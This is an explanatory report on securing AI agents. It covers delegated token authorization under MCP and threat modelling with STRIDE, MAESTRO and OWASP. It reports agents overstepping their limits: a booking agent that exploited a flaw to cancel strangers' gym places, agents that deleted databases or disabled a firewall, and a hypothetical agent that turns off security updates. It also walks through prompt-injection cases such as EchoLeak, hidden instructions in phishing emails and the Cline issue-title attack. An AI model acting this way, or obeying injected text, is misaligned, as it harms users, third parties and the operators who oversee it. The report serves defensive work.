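The accounts of the case go back to one ABC News report on 10 August 2026, which drew on Andrew's own experience. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, used the milder phrase "unapproved modifications". It classed the case as specification gaming, in which a system achieves its literal objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

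ASD also told companies that run online services to expect agents to find such flaws quickly and in large numbers. That is probably the more useful lesson, since the gym had not installed an agent or agreed to deal with one, and the person who lost a place had no connection with OpenClaw. Andrew had the agent write to the booking software's supplier about the flaw, and IBTimes UK indicates that the supplier has closed it. The newspaper also notes that the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and that nobody has reported any charges.

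### Have criminals used prompt injection?

Criminals have started writing text for AI models to read, but there is much less evidence that they have made money from it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The attackers designed the emails to deceive both the recipient and any assistant that might summarise them. Barracuda sells email protection, and the report gives no count of the emails and no confirmed loss.

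Intrinsec's catalogue contains 20 incidents that it classes as real, alongside 16 research cases. Only two of the 20 come under indirect prompt injection, and neither resembles an attack on the refund agent:

- Microsoft found 31 companies that had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The buttons opened an assistant with instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. This is underhand marketing, and the user had to click.
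- The security firm SentinelOne found a malicious program for Apple computers that carried fake error messages. If an analyst used an LLM to examine the program, the model could report the errors as genuine and lead the analyst to give up.

The malicious program shows that criminals consider that a model may read what they write. But in both cases a person got a misleading answer, and no agent moved money or sent out records.

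The most serious example may be one that Intrinsec classes as research. Cline, a programming tool, used an agent to sort problem reports, which anyone could file in its public GitHub repository. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan showed that a report's title could lead the agent to run commands, which could be used to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who updated during the next eight hours. Khan has said that another person found his test and used it against Cline. If he is right, a prompt injection led to a real attack on several thousand computers, though OpenClaw was not itself malicious.

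Criminals could persuade users to install malicious software, which was easier than manipulating a model. Early in 2026, Bitdefender examined "skills", add-ons that users install to give OpenClaw new abilities, and found malicious behaviour in about 17% of them. Many downloaded further programs, including one that steals passwords from Apple computers. Intrinsec similarly concludes that much of the damage to companies comes from ordinary phishing and stolen accounts, combined with AI features that have too much access.

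This should not be very reassuring. Stolen tokens are worth more when companies connect more systems, and attackers usually keep using a method until it stops working. The TCS survey found few companies with agents that work safely across applications, so there may not have been many refund agents to attack yet.

### Would a fixed pipeline have prevented these cases?

A fixed pipeline blocks an attack that depends on a step no developer wrote, but it doesn't help when an attacker has stolen the token or controls the code. Some of the accidents are harder to classify, because the agent was doing work that no fixed pipeline could do.

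| Case | With a fixed pipeline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prevented | Code that copies chosen fields would not have combined a stranger's email with confidential files |
| Leak between ChatGPT accounts | Prevented | Stored text could not have started a search of Gmail |
| Supabase demonstration | Prevented | Code that displays tickets would have had no step that reads the secret table |
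| False Sentry errors | Prevented | The error would have remained text in a report |
| Yue's mailbox | Prevented | A sorting rule that works on a small mailbox applies the same conditions to a large one |
| Gym booking | Prevented | A booking script would not have looked for a way to cancel other people's places, though the flaw would have remained |
| Counterfeit email package | Shared | Any program that sent mail through the package would have leaked it |
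| Salesloft Drift | Shared | An ordinary integration also stores tokens |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Shared | The same "Allow All" token would have been equally useful to a thief |
| Replit, Railway and Opus 5 deletions | Unclear | The alternative was a human developer |
| Files behind junctions | Unclear | An ordinary cleanup script can make the same mistake |
| Copilot and labelled emails | Unclear | An ordinary search feature can ignore a label too |

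The first group contains the demonstrations and two accidents, one involving a mailbox and the other a gym class. All the thefts with confirmed victims are in the second group. This division could be a starting point for arguing that agents have added little to the losses so far.

But the second group depends on how widely companies grant access. A web form that creates sales leads needs permission to add records to Salesforce. A chat assistant that answers customers' questions also needs permission to read some records, and an office agent that might do anything for its user gives that user a reason to click "Allow All". Thieves could have stolen a fixed integration's tokens in the same way, but perhaps would have got less with them. The IFTTT studies found excessive permissions long before agents were common, so the difference is one of degree, and none of these cases shows how large it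 is.

It is fair to compare the deletions by agents with those by people. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts source code, accidentally deleted the live database while trying to repair a copy. Several of the backup methods were not working, and the company lost about six hours of data. An agent can probably make such a mistake sooner, because it can act on a wrong guess in seconds and may search for credentials that a colleague would have asked for. It is unknown whether an agent makes more of these mistakes per task than a tired engineer.

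### What public reports miss

Context.ai hired a well-known forensic firm, informed one customer and shut down the affected systems, but it learned only a month later, with help from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. A successful prompt injection could be even harder to notice, because the log would show the company's own agent making a permitted call with a valid token. If the refund agent sent one order history to the wrong address, the shop might never find out.

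Small errors, such as a £38 refund for the wrong kettle, also rarely become public. Companies that notice a mistake often have no duty to report it, particularly if it involved no personal data. The cases that reach the press tend to be dramatic or funny, and some rest on very little evidence. In October 2026, for instance, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season.

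Most of the incident catalogues come from companies that sell protection, and their totals depend on what they count. Cyera, a data security company, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Intrinsec's 20 real incidents include attacks, accidents and an experiment in which a security firm distributed a disguised skill that reached about 26,000 agents.

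The reports are probably also biased against agents. When a conventional integration leaks a token or a script deletes the wrong folder, reporters have less reason to cover it, and it won't appear in a catalogue of AI incidents. To compare agents with conventional software, we would need the number of failures per thousand tasks for each, counted the same way. No public source gives that figure for agents or for the pipelines they run alongside.

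## Whose permissions does an agent use?

When the refund agent calls `query_orders`, the shop's database uses the access token sent with the request to determine which orders it may return. The shop's developer can supply that token in three main ways. The agent can use an account that several of the shop's programs share, act with the rights of the employee it is helping, or have its own identity that receives rights for one task at a time.

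Suppose the database holds 60,000 orders. Priya, who works in customer support, can open the 20,000 from her region, and three of those are Dana's.

| Arrangement | Orders the agent can read | Who appears in the log | What a stolen token opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | All 60,000 | The shared account | Everything that any program on the account needs, often for months |
| Priya's rights | The 20,000 in her region | Priya, and the agent if the database records it | Whatever Priya allowed the agent to do, until the token expires |
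| Own identity, rights per task | Dana's three | The refund agent and the task | Dana's three orders, for a few minutes |

A service account belongs to software, not a person. The shop probably already has one for its nightly sales report, so lending it to the agent takes a few minutes. But nobody can then tell from the log which of them read a particular order. A leaked token is also awkward to cancel, because every program that shares it stops working. In May 2026, six government agencies warned in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that criminals can steal keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect poorly. The agencies were Australia's government cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

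If the agent uses Priya's rights, it can't show her an order that she couldn't open herself. But Dana's email may arrive at three in the morning, and the mail provider's webhook would then start the agent without any employee asking. To let the agent use Priya's rights at that hour, the developer would have to store a token from her. The log would list refunds under her name that the agent made while she was asleep, and the agent would stop working when she left the company. Her rights are also wider than any one refund needs, because the shop set them for a person who deals with thousands of customers.

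ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys, listing every agent in a registry, and refusing any that isn't listed. They also want credentials to expire when the job is finished. For Dana's email, the shop's code could read the sender's address and request a token that covers only the orders under that address, a refund of no more than the price paid, and a reply to the same address. The code has to set these limits before the model reads the message, or a stranger's text could influence them. If Dana had bought the kettle under another address, the query would return nothing and an employee would have to take over.

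A separate identity doesn't by itself limit what an agent can access. If the shop created an account called `refund-agent` and gave it access to every table, the agent could read as much as it could through the shared account. But the log would be clearer, and the shop could cancel the account without stopping the sales report.

### How delegated access works, step by step

Suppose Priya uses the agent as an assistant during the day, and `query_orders` runs on an MCP server. Her support software is the client. A third program, the authorization server, issues the tokens.

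1. **Consent.** As with IFTTT and Dropbox, Priya logs in and approves the scopes that the client requests. The request also names the server that the client wants to use.
2. **Issue.** The client trades the code it gets back for a token that carries those scopes and names the orders server as its intended recipient.
3. **Exchange.** If the orders server needs something from another system, such as a delivery date from the warehouse, it obtains a separate, narrower token for that system.
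4. **Check.** Each system checks the token on every request before it returns anything.

An attacker who intercepts the code in step 2 could try to redeem it. MCP therefore requires a method called PKCE, in which the client invents a random value, the verifier, and sends only a hash of it with the first request:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The client must produce the verifier to redeem the code. Someone who has stolen only the code doesn't have the verifier and can't feasibly work it out from the hash.

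The token that Priya's client receives might contain the following fields, along with a signature:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "priya",
  "client_id": "refund-agent",
  "aud": "orders-server",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the program acting for her, the intended recipient (or audience), the scope, and the expiry time in seconds. A server that logs both `sub` and `client_id` can later distinguish an order Priya opened herself from one the agent opened for her.

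In step 3, the orders server can prove that it is acting for Priya by showing her token to an authorization server that the warehouse trusts. It gets back a token with a different recipient and a smaller scope, for example one that only allows reading delivery dates.

In step 4, the orders server checks the signature, issuer, recipient, expiry time and scope. It then has to apply the shop's own rules, because `orders:read` doesn't specify which orders. If the server skipped this step, Priya's agent could read all 60,000 orders. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists that omission among the common mistakes, along with using scopes such as `full-access` and requesting unrelated permissions to avoid asking the user again later.

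The same document recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when an operation needs them. For this to work, the server has to tell the client which scopes are missing. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends this but doesn't require it. When a server names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. A client that asks for an extra scope should also ask again for the ones it already had, so a token's permissions tend to grow. If Priya's assistant needs `refunds:write` once on Monday, its token may still include that scope on Friday.

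### Why a token for one service must not go to another

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. If the agent sent Priya's orders token to the courier's server, the courier could query the shop's orders, and so could anyone who had broken into the courier's systems.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) addresses this with two rules. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it must not pass a client's token on to another system. If a thief steals a token issued for the courier and tries it on the orders server, the server rejects it under the first rule. The shop also needs the second rule, because the orders server would accept a token issued for it even if the courier sent it. Only the ban on passing tokens on keeps the courier from getting one.

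Forwarding a token causes problems even if nobody steals it. Suppose the orders server forwarded Priya's token to the warehouse. The warehouse's log might then list the orders server's request as coming from Priya's software, which would mislead anyone investigating a leak. The token might also go unchecked if the developers of each system expected the other system to check it. The Model Context Protocol project warns that forwarding tokens can create a confused deputy, and that clients can bypass a server's limits on the number of requests by using a token directly with the system behind it.

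### What MCP changed in July 2026

The recipient field dates back to at least June 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) project published a specification that required clients to name the server they wanted a token for. The July 2026 version, still the latest in late November, made six smaller changes to authorization.

The most important new rule concerns clients that deal with many authorization servers. The refund agent's client might use one for the shop, one for the courier and one for the payment provider, and an attacker might control another. In a mix-up attack, the client receives a code from the honest payment provider but sends it to the attacker's server to redeem. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the attacker the verifier as well. To prevent this, an authorization server should include its name in its response, and the client must compare that name with the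 server it meant to use before redeeming the code.

This defence fails if the honest server leaves its name out, which the specification still permits. The Model Context Protocol project expects a future version to require clients to reject responses without the name. Clients must also now keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. The remaining changes deal with desktop programs, renewing tokens, finding a server's settings, and the growing list of scopes described above.

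The Model Context Protocol project is also changing how clients identify themselves to authorization servers. Clients could previously register automatically with each new server. The project now prefers each client to publish one document about itself at a web address it controls, and will eventually remove automatic registration. The document proves who controls the address. If the client runs on someone's own computer, though, the document can't prove which local program will receive the authorization code, so a malicious program could impersonate a well-known client.

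*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), written for the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the release a decisive hardening of the protocol's security. The security vendor Tigera objects in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that all six changes concern how a client authenticates to a server, leaving agent identity, delegation, audit and authorization of each request to the companies that use MCP. Tigera is mostly right. MCP servers must validate the token on every request, but a valid token doesn't have to name the task, so the orders server may be unable to distinguish the run that handled Dana's email from the previous one.

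### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Under MCP's ordinary rules, each employee approves each server. In a company with 200 employees and 15 servers, that could mean 3,000 approvals with no consistent policy. An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to work applications. Carleton announced in June that the extension was stable (*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026).

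Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange of tokens. For Priya it would go like this:

1. Priya logs in through the identity provider, and the client keeps an ID token, a signed record of her login.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the orders server. The provider checks the company's policy, such as whether Priya belongs to the support group.
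3. If the policy allows it, the provider returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains this as a short-lived statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server.
4. The client takes the ID-JAG to the orders server's own authorization server. According to Anthropic, that server checks the issuer, signature, recipient, client and expiry time before it issues an access token.
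5. The client calls the orders server with the access token.

Each token permits less than the one before it. The ID token shows that Priya has logged in, the ID-JAG lets her reach one server through one client, and the access token allows certain operations there. Atlassian, whose project-management products support the extension, stresses that each product's authorization server still controls the access tokens. The shop's identity provider could therefore let Priya connect to Atlassian without deciding which operations her token allows.

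The company can also withdraw Priya's access in one place when she leaves. The documentation describes this as immediate, but an access token that a server has already issued might keep working until it expires unless the server cancels it. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and seven companies, including Figma and Supabase, supported it on their servers.

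The extension removes the consent screen for each server, where Priya could have seen what her assistant can reach. Every server the administrator approved for her group connects when she first logs in. If the administrator approves a mailbox, the order database and an email sender for the whole support team, every assistant on the team meets Willison's three conditions for data theft, even if its user only needed the database. The exchange also begins with a person's login, so it suits Priya's assistant better than a refund agent that a webhook starts at night.

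### NIST is still planning its project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet published a practical guide to agent identity. The February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify and authorize agents, audit what they do, and limit prompt injection.

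More than 600 formal responses arrived, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, describes a planned demonstration of how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents. In mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and was still inviting views on the project's scope. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre. Its page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".)

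According to a NIST post based on the comments, many of the identity problems with agents have troubled organisations for decades. The IFTTT studies support this, because they found excess permissions in a system with no language model. A company therefore doesn't have to wait for NIST before giving its agents separate accounts and narrower tokens.

### How a procurement agent's rights spread

ASD's ACSC and its partners use a hypothetical company to illustrate privilege risks, one of the five risk categories in their guidance. The company's procurement agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

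An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and so gains the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit log looks normal because it shows a trusted agent doing the kind of work the company gave it.

The minor tool didn't need access to the company's finances. It became dangerous because whoever controlled it could act with the agent's permissions. Trust between agents extends those permissions further. Suppose another agent pays any invoice that the procurement agent has approved. The procurement agent can then move money from the company's bank account, although no administrator granted it that right. A reviewer would have to check which agents act on its output as well as its own list of permissions.

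The review at deployment may have been sound at the time, when no other agent relied on this one. Software can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it checks permissions once at start-up and then reuses the result. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that sorts support tickets keeps relying on old authorization decisions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

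The agencies recommend that a central service check identity and authorization for every request. In the procurement case, this would stop the attacker from using a permission that the company had since withdrawn, but not from approving a payment, which the agent is still entitled to do. Giving the minor tool separate, narrow credentials would help more, as would having a payment agent compare each invoice with the original contract.

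### What a permission check can't tell

Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack, often by a large factor. Suppose one malicious email in a thousand succeeds, and each success exposes every order the token can read. The average exposure per malicious email is then 60,000 × 0.001 = 60 orders with the shared account, 20 with Priya's rights, and 0.003 with a token for one customer. In the last case, the orders belong to the customer whose address the email came from, and the reply can go only to that address. The success rate is still one in a thousand in all three cases, because the token doesn't affect how the model interprets the email.

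A permission check considers who is asking, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to. Suppose Priya asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and a message from an outsider leads the model to send that person a supplier's confidential price list from her mailbox. The software makes two checks:

- May Priya's assistant read Priya's mailbox? Yes.
- May Priya's assistant send an email to this address? Yes, Priya can write to anyone.

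Both answers are correct. The checks don't cover where the outgoing message's contents came from or whose text led the model to send it. In the EchoLeak demonstration, too, Microsoft 365 Copilot used only documents that the employee was allowed to open.

Checking the requester's permissions helps in some cases. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and delete the firewall's logs, and it does both because its permissions cover both. The company could have prevented this by allowing only what both the agent and the requester were permitted to do. That rule wouldn't protect Priya's price list, because the software has recorded Priya as the requester and the outsider has no account to check.

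A token for one task can also permit the wrong result. If Dana had falsely claimed that her kettle arrived cracked, her token would still have allowed a £38 refund for order 4471, because the shop issued the token for that purpose.

It is harder to create a narrow token for Priya's assistant than for the refund agent, because nobody knows in advance whom she will need to write to. The shop could prevent this leak by letting the assistant write only to people she has already corresponded with, but then the assistant could not send her first message to a new supplier.

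## How does a threat model change when an agent replaces a webhook?

Permission checks can't show whose text led an agent to act, so before the agent goes live, a company has to look for ways the wrong person's text could steer it. The usual tool is a threat model, like the one Fernandes and colleagues wrote for IFTTT. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, describes threat modelling as a repeatable process in which a team sets out what it is building, works out what can go wrong, decides how to respond, and checks whether the response was good enough. Replacing a webhook with an agent mostly changes the first two steps.

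### STRIDE applied to the refund pipeline

Security engineers often start with a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the programs, the stores of data, the flows between them, and the trust boundaries that those flows cross. In words, the diagram of the fixed refund pipeline looks like this:

1. The payment provider sends a signed notice across a trust boundary to the shop's receiver.
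2. The receiver asks the provider's API for the amount, the customer and any reason the customer typed.
3. The receiver writes the refund into the customer record.
4. The receiver posts a line in the support team's chat.

Only two designed flows carry refund data onward, one to the customer record and the other to the chat channel.

The reviewer then looks for threats to each part of the diagram. A common checklist is STRIDE, named for the initials of six threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox.

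| Threat | Meaning | In the refund pipeline | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger posts a notice of a refund that never happened | The signature |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a notice on its way to the shop | The signature, which covers the whole body |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | An employee edits a refund entry and denies it | A log that employees can't change |
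| Information disclosure | Letting data reach people who shouldn't see it | Outside contractors read the chat notices | Limits on who can join the channel |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone floods the receiving address with false notices | Rejecting bad signatures early and limiting requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | An intruder in the receiver uses its database token to rewrite whole customer records | A token limited to the refund fields |

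Working through the table can reveal gaps that are easy to overlook. For example, if the provider denied sending a notice, the signature wouldn't prove otherwise, because the shop holds the same secret and could have signed the notice itself. The shop would need the provider's own record of the refund.

### STRIDE applied to the refund agent

The agent's diagram has the model in the middle. The mail provider's webhook starts the shop's program, which sends the model instructions and tool descriptions. The model receives text from the mailbox through `read_mail` and from the database through `query_orders`. It can reach the payment provider through `issue_refund` and any email address through `send_mail`. The outside parties now include everyone who can write to the support mailbox.

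All six threats still apply, but the pipeline's defences no longer cover them.

| Threat | In the refund agent | Why the pipeline's defence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes in Dana's name and asks about her orders | The webhook's signature identifies only the mail provider |
| Tampering | An email changes what the agent does next | Nobody altered a message, so there is no alteration to detect |
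| Repudiation | The agent refunds the wrong order and nobody can tell which text led to it | The log shows the call but not its cause |
| Information disclosure | The agent emails one customer's orders to another | `send_mail` can reach any address, not just one channel |
| Denial of service | A flood of long emails uses up the shop's budget for the model | The mail provider correctly signs the notice for each email |
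| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gets the agent to refund an old order | The agent already has the right to make refunds |

STRIDE is still a good way to name what can go wrong, but it is harder to apply to this diagram because, as Bishop Fox points out, an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The refund agent runs a loop, keeps Dana's email in its context, carries data from the database into a reply, and chooses the next step. A reviewer could examine the equivalent parts of the pipeline's diagram separately.

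Authenticating the sender helps less than it did in the pipeline, because a customer with a genuine order can still send the agent hostile text. The shop's own database can also contain text that strangers wrote, such as a delivery note. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, therefore treats every interface where an agent receives or emits information as a trust boundary.

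Reviewing the tools one at a time would also miss what they can do together. `query_orders` only returns data to the agent, and `send_mail` can't read any records, so each might pass a review. But an agent with both can send any order to any address, and so meets Willison's three conditions for data theft. OWASP warns that agents can chain tools in ways that bypass the limits each API enforces. The agent's authority is therefore the sum of its tools' permissions, and a reviewer who follows David C's advice would assume that an attacker can use all of it.

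### How many flows are possible?

The pipeline's code contains every flow, but the agent's contains no list of flows from one tool to another, so the reviewer has to derive one from the tool list. A cautious reviewer assumes that whatever a read tool returns can influence any later call to a write tool. An agent with r read tools and w write tools then has r × w possible flows. The refund agent has 2 × 2 = 4, all of which it used for Dana's refund:

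| | To `issue_refund` | To `send_mail` |
|---|---|---|
| From `read_mail` | The order number | Her address |
| From `query_orders` | The price of the kettle | The amount named in the reply |

The shop can't simply remove a flow that a normal refund needs. It has to restrict what may pass along each one.

An agent with ten read tools and eight write tools has 80 possible flows, 20 times as many as the refund agent, with only four and a half times as many tools. A ninth write tool would add ten more. These figures leave out the influence of one read tool on another, such as when an email determines which order the agent looks up.

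The number of possible sequences grows much faster. If an agent with n tools can make up to five calls, in any order and with repeats, the number of sequences is

n + n² + n³ + n⁴ + n⁵

This comes to 1,364 possible call sequences for four tools and 3,368,420 for twenty. Dana's refund followed one of the 1,364. In 1,044 of them, at least one write call comes after a read call, so text the agent has read could influence what it changes or sends. The other 320 contain only reads, only writes, or all their writes before any reads.

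These numbers count every possible sequence of calls, however unlikely. Many of the sequences are pointless, such as five calls to `read_mail` in a row, and a model would rarely choose them, so an agent with twenty tools isn't 2,500 times as dangerous as one with four. But the count is too low in one respect, because it ignores the arguments. A call to `issue_refund` counts once, although the agent could make it for any of the shop's 60,000 orders.

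Reviewing the flows is more practical than testing every sequence. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 80 flows can finish in a working day. Testing all 3,368,420 sequences at one per second would take 39 days, and a model might act differently the next time.

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) argues that trust boundaries are no longer static with an agent, because the model's behaviour defines them at run time. This is true of an agent that discovers new tools as it works. If the agent has a fixed list of tools, the boundaries stay where they are, and the model only determines which ones a run crosses.

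To model the threats from an agent, a company needs to know which tools the agent has. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that only 21% of executives claimed complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The figure appears in a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which has an interest in the problem because it is connected with a security standard for AI agents.

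### Harm without an attacker

STRIDE helps a reviewer think about what an attacker might do, but a reviewer who looks only for attackers could miss harm that an agent causes without one. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database on Replit, and the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking was trying to help its user.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which the user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check and the agent went on to change the firewall and stop services until the whole system was inaccessible. Each tool call seemed justifiable on its own, so a check of individual calls might have approved them all. In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

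For problems like these, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst takes each action the system can perform and asks how it could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it to. For `issue_refund`, the answers might be:

- The agent doesn't refund a customer who is entitled to one.
- The agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify.
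- The agent makes a refund at the wrong time, such as after the customer's bank has already reversed the payment.
- The agent stops too soon, after refunding one of two broken items.

This also works for attacks. A malicious email and an honest misunderstanding can both lead to a refund for an order that doesn't qualify, and a limit in the code behind `issue_refund` can prevent that refund in either case. But STPA doesn't cover how likely an attacker is to try or which messages to watch for, so it works better alongside STRIDE than as a replacement for it.

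### When the analysis goes out of date

The threat model for the fixed pipeline stays valid until a developer changes the code, the permissions or the systems it connects. The agent's threat model also depends on the tool descriptions, the instructions and the version of the language model.

If the shop adds an `edit_customer` tool to an agent with two read tools, this creates two new flows, and a stranger's email could now lead to a changed delivery address. A changed tool description may be harder to notice than a new tool, because the owner of an MCP server can rewrite it without changing the shop's code. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so rewording a description could redirect calls from one tool to another.

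A new model version doesn't change the four flows, but it may change how often attacks along them succeed. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate was over 30 times higher against Mythos 5 than against Sonnet 5. A shop that switched models without repeating its tests could make its agent much more or less safe without knowing it.

Leath and Huang consider this kind of drift the main problem in practice. Their scanner, TITO, compares each proposed code change with the existing code, shows the developer only the threats that the change adds, and can block the change if those threats are serious enough. This is a sensible way to catch `edit_customer`, but a scan triggered by the shop's developers changing something won't run when a courier rewrites a tool description. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that companies should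 also run a fixed set of attacks automatically after each model update or change of instructions.

The simplest precaution is to list the agent's tools, tool descriptions, instructions and model version at the top of the threat model. If any of these differs from what the agent is using, the analysis needs review.

### OWASP's lists of agent threats

Reviewers can use lists of known threats to find problems they might miss by looking only at the diagram. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories. Eight of them apply to the refund agent, or would if the shop extended it a little.

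| Category | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email replaces the task of handling a complaint with the sender's own aim |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses `send_mail` to send out order records |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The database token opens tables that no refund needs |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A counterfeit mail package copies every reply to its author |
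| Unexpected code execution | Doesn't arise, because no tool lets the agent run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false refund rule enters notes that later runs read, if the shop adds such notes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Doesn't arise with a single agent |
| Cascading failures | A wrong refund sets off the old webhook pipeline, which records it and announces it to the support team |
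| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing closing note leads an employee to approve a false claim |
| Rogue agents | The agent starts ignoring the 30-day rule without any attacker |

The categories overlap. If an email leads the agent to send order records to a stranger, the attack is a goal hijack and tool misuse, and also privilege abuse if the database token was too broad. This doesn't matter much for a checklist, but when incidents are counted by category, the sum can exceed the number of incidents.

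Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, and they give an example for most of the categories. Some of the examples, such as the deletion on Replit, happened to real users. But their example of goal hijack, EchoLeak, was a demonstration with no known victims. The examples are better evidence that these failures are possible than that companies often suffer them.

The longer OWASP guide lists 17 threats, including some that have no category of their own in the top ten. One is resource overload, in which an attacker makes the agent use up computing power or money. Another is overwhelming the people who check the agent's decisions. The guide also suggests mitigations and includes questions that help readers find the relevant threats, such as whether the agent determines its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. The refund agent determines its own steps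 but doesn't rely on stored memory, so the shop can set most of the memory threats aside until it adds memory.

OWASP thinks STRIDE and similar methods must be expanded or mapped to cover AI. But it doesn't require readers to use a particular one, because an unfamiliar method can put newcomers off.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it. Where STRIDE sorts threats by the kind of harm, MAESTRO sorts them by the part of the system where they arise. Its seven layers correspond to these parts of the refund agent:

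1. Foundation models: the model that reads Dana's email
2. Data operations: the mailbox and the order records
3. Agent frameworks: the program that runs the loop and passes on tool calls
4. Deployment infrastructure: the servers and the stored tokens
5. Evaluation and observability: the tests and the logs
6. Security and compliance: the access rules, which affect every other layer
7. Agent ecosystem: the courier's MCP server and other companies' agents

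A team can use the layers to check for parts that its diagram may leave out, such as the log that an investigator would need later, and to trace an attack across the system. For example, an email enters as data and influences the model, whose tool call passes through the agent's program and reaches the payment provider with a valid token. The teams responsible for the four layers might each see nothing wrong. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, says that older methods also miss problems such as data poisoning and collusion between agents.

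Leath and Huang used TITO to scan an agent with five tools for running commands, reading and writing files, browsing the web, querying a database and sending notifications. The scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. Four were of medium severity, and in each, data crossed a trust boundary without a check. Together, these four formed an unchecked route from a user's message to the database, which is much more serious than a medium-severity threat.

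This illustrates well why threats need to be considered together, but it is weaker evidence for MAESTRO. Leath and Huang were promoting their own scanner, and they didn't report what a careful reviewer would have found in the same code with STRIDE alone. The scanner also covers only the first three layers, because the others depend on things that are hard to see in source code. Its critical finding was that the program sent an OpenAI API key to an outside address in a request header. OpenAI's API normally receives keys that way, so this may not have been a fault. If, as they also write, every agent with access to tools has critical findings, then a critical finding can't help a shop choose between two agents.

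*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent. So the framework has been useful to people other than its inventor, though a prototype can't show whether MAESTRO prevents incidents in a working company.

### MITRE ATLAS and attack graphs

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. The catalogue gives security teams a shared vocabulary for describing and comparing incidents. For example, if a log showed that the refund agent had sent an order history to a stranger, an analyst could record the tactic as exfiltration.

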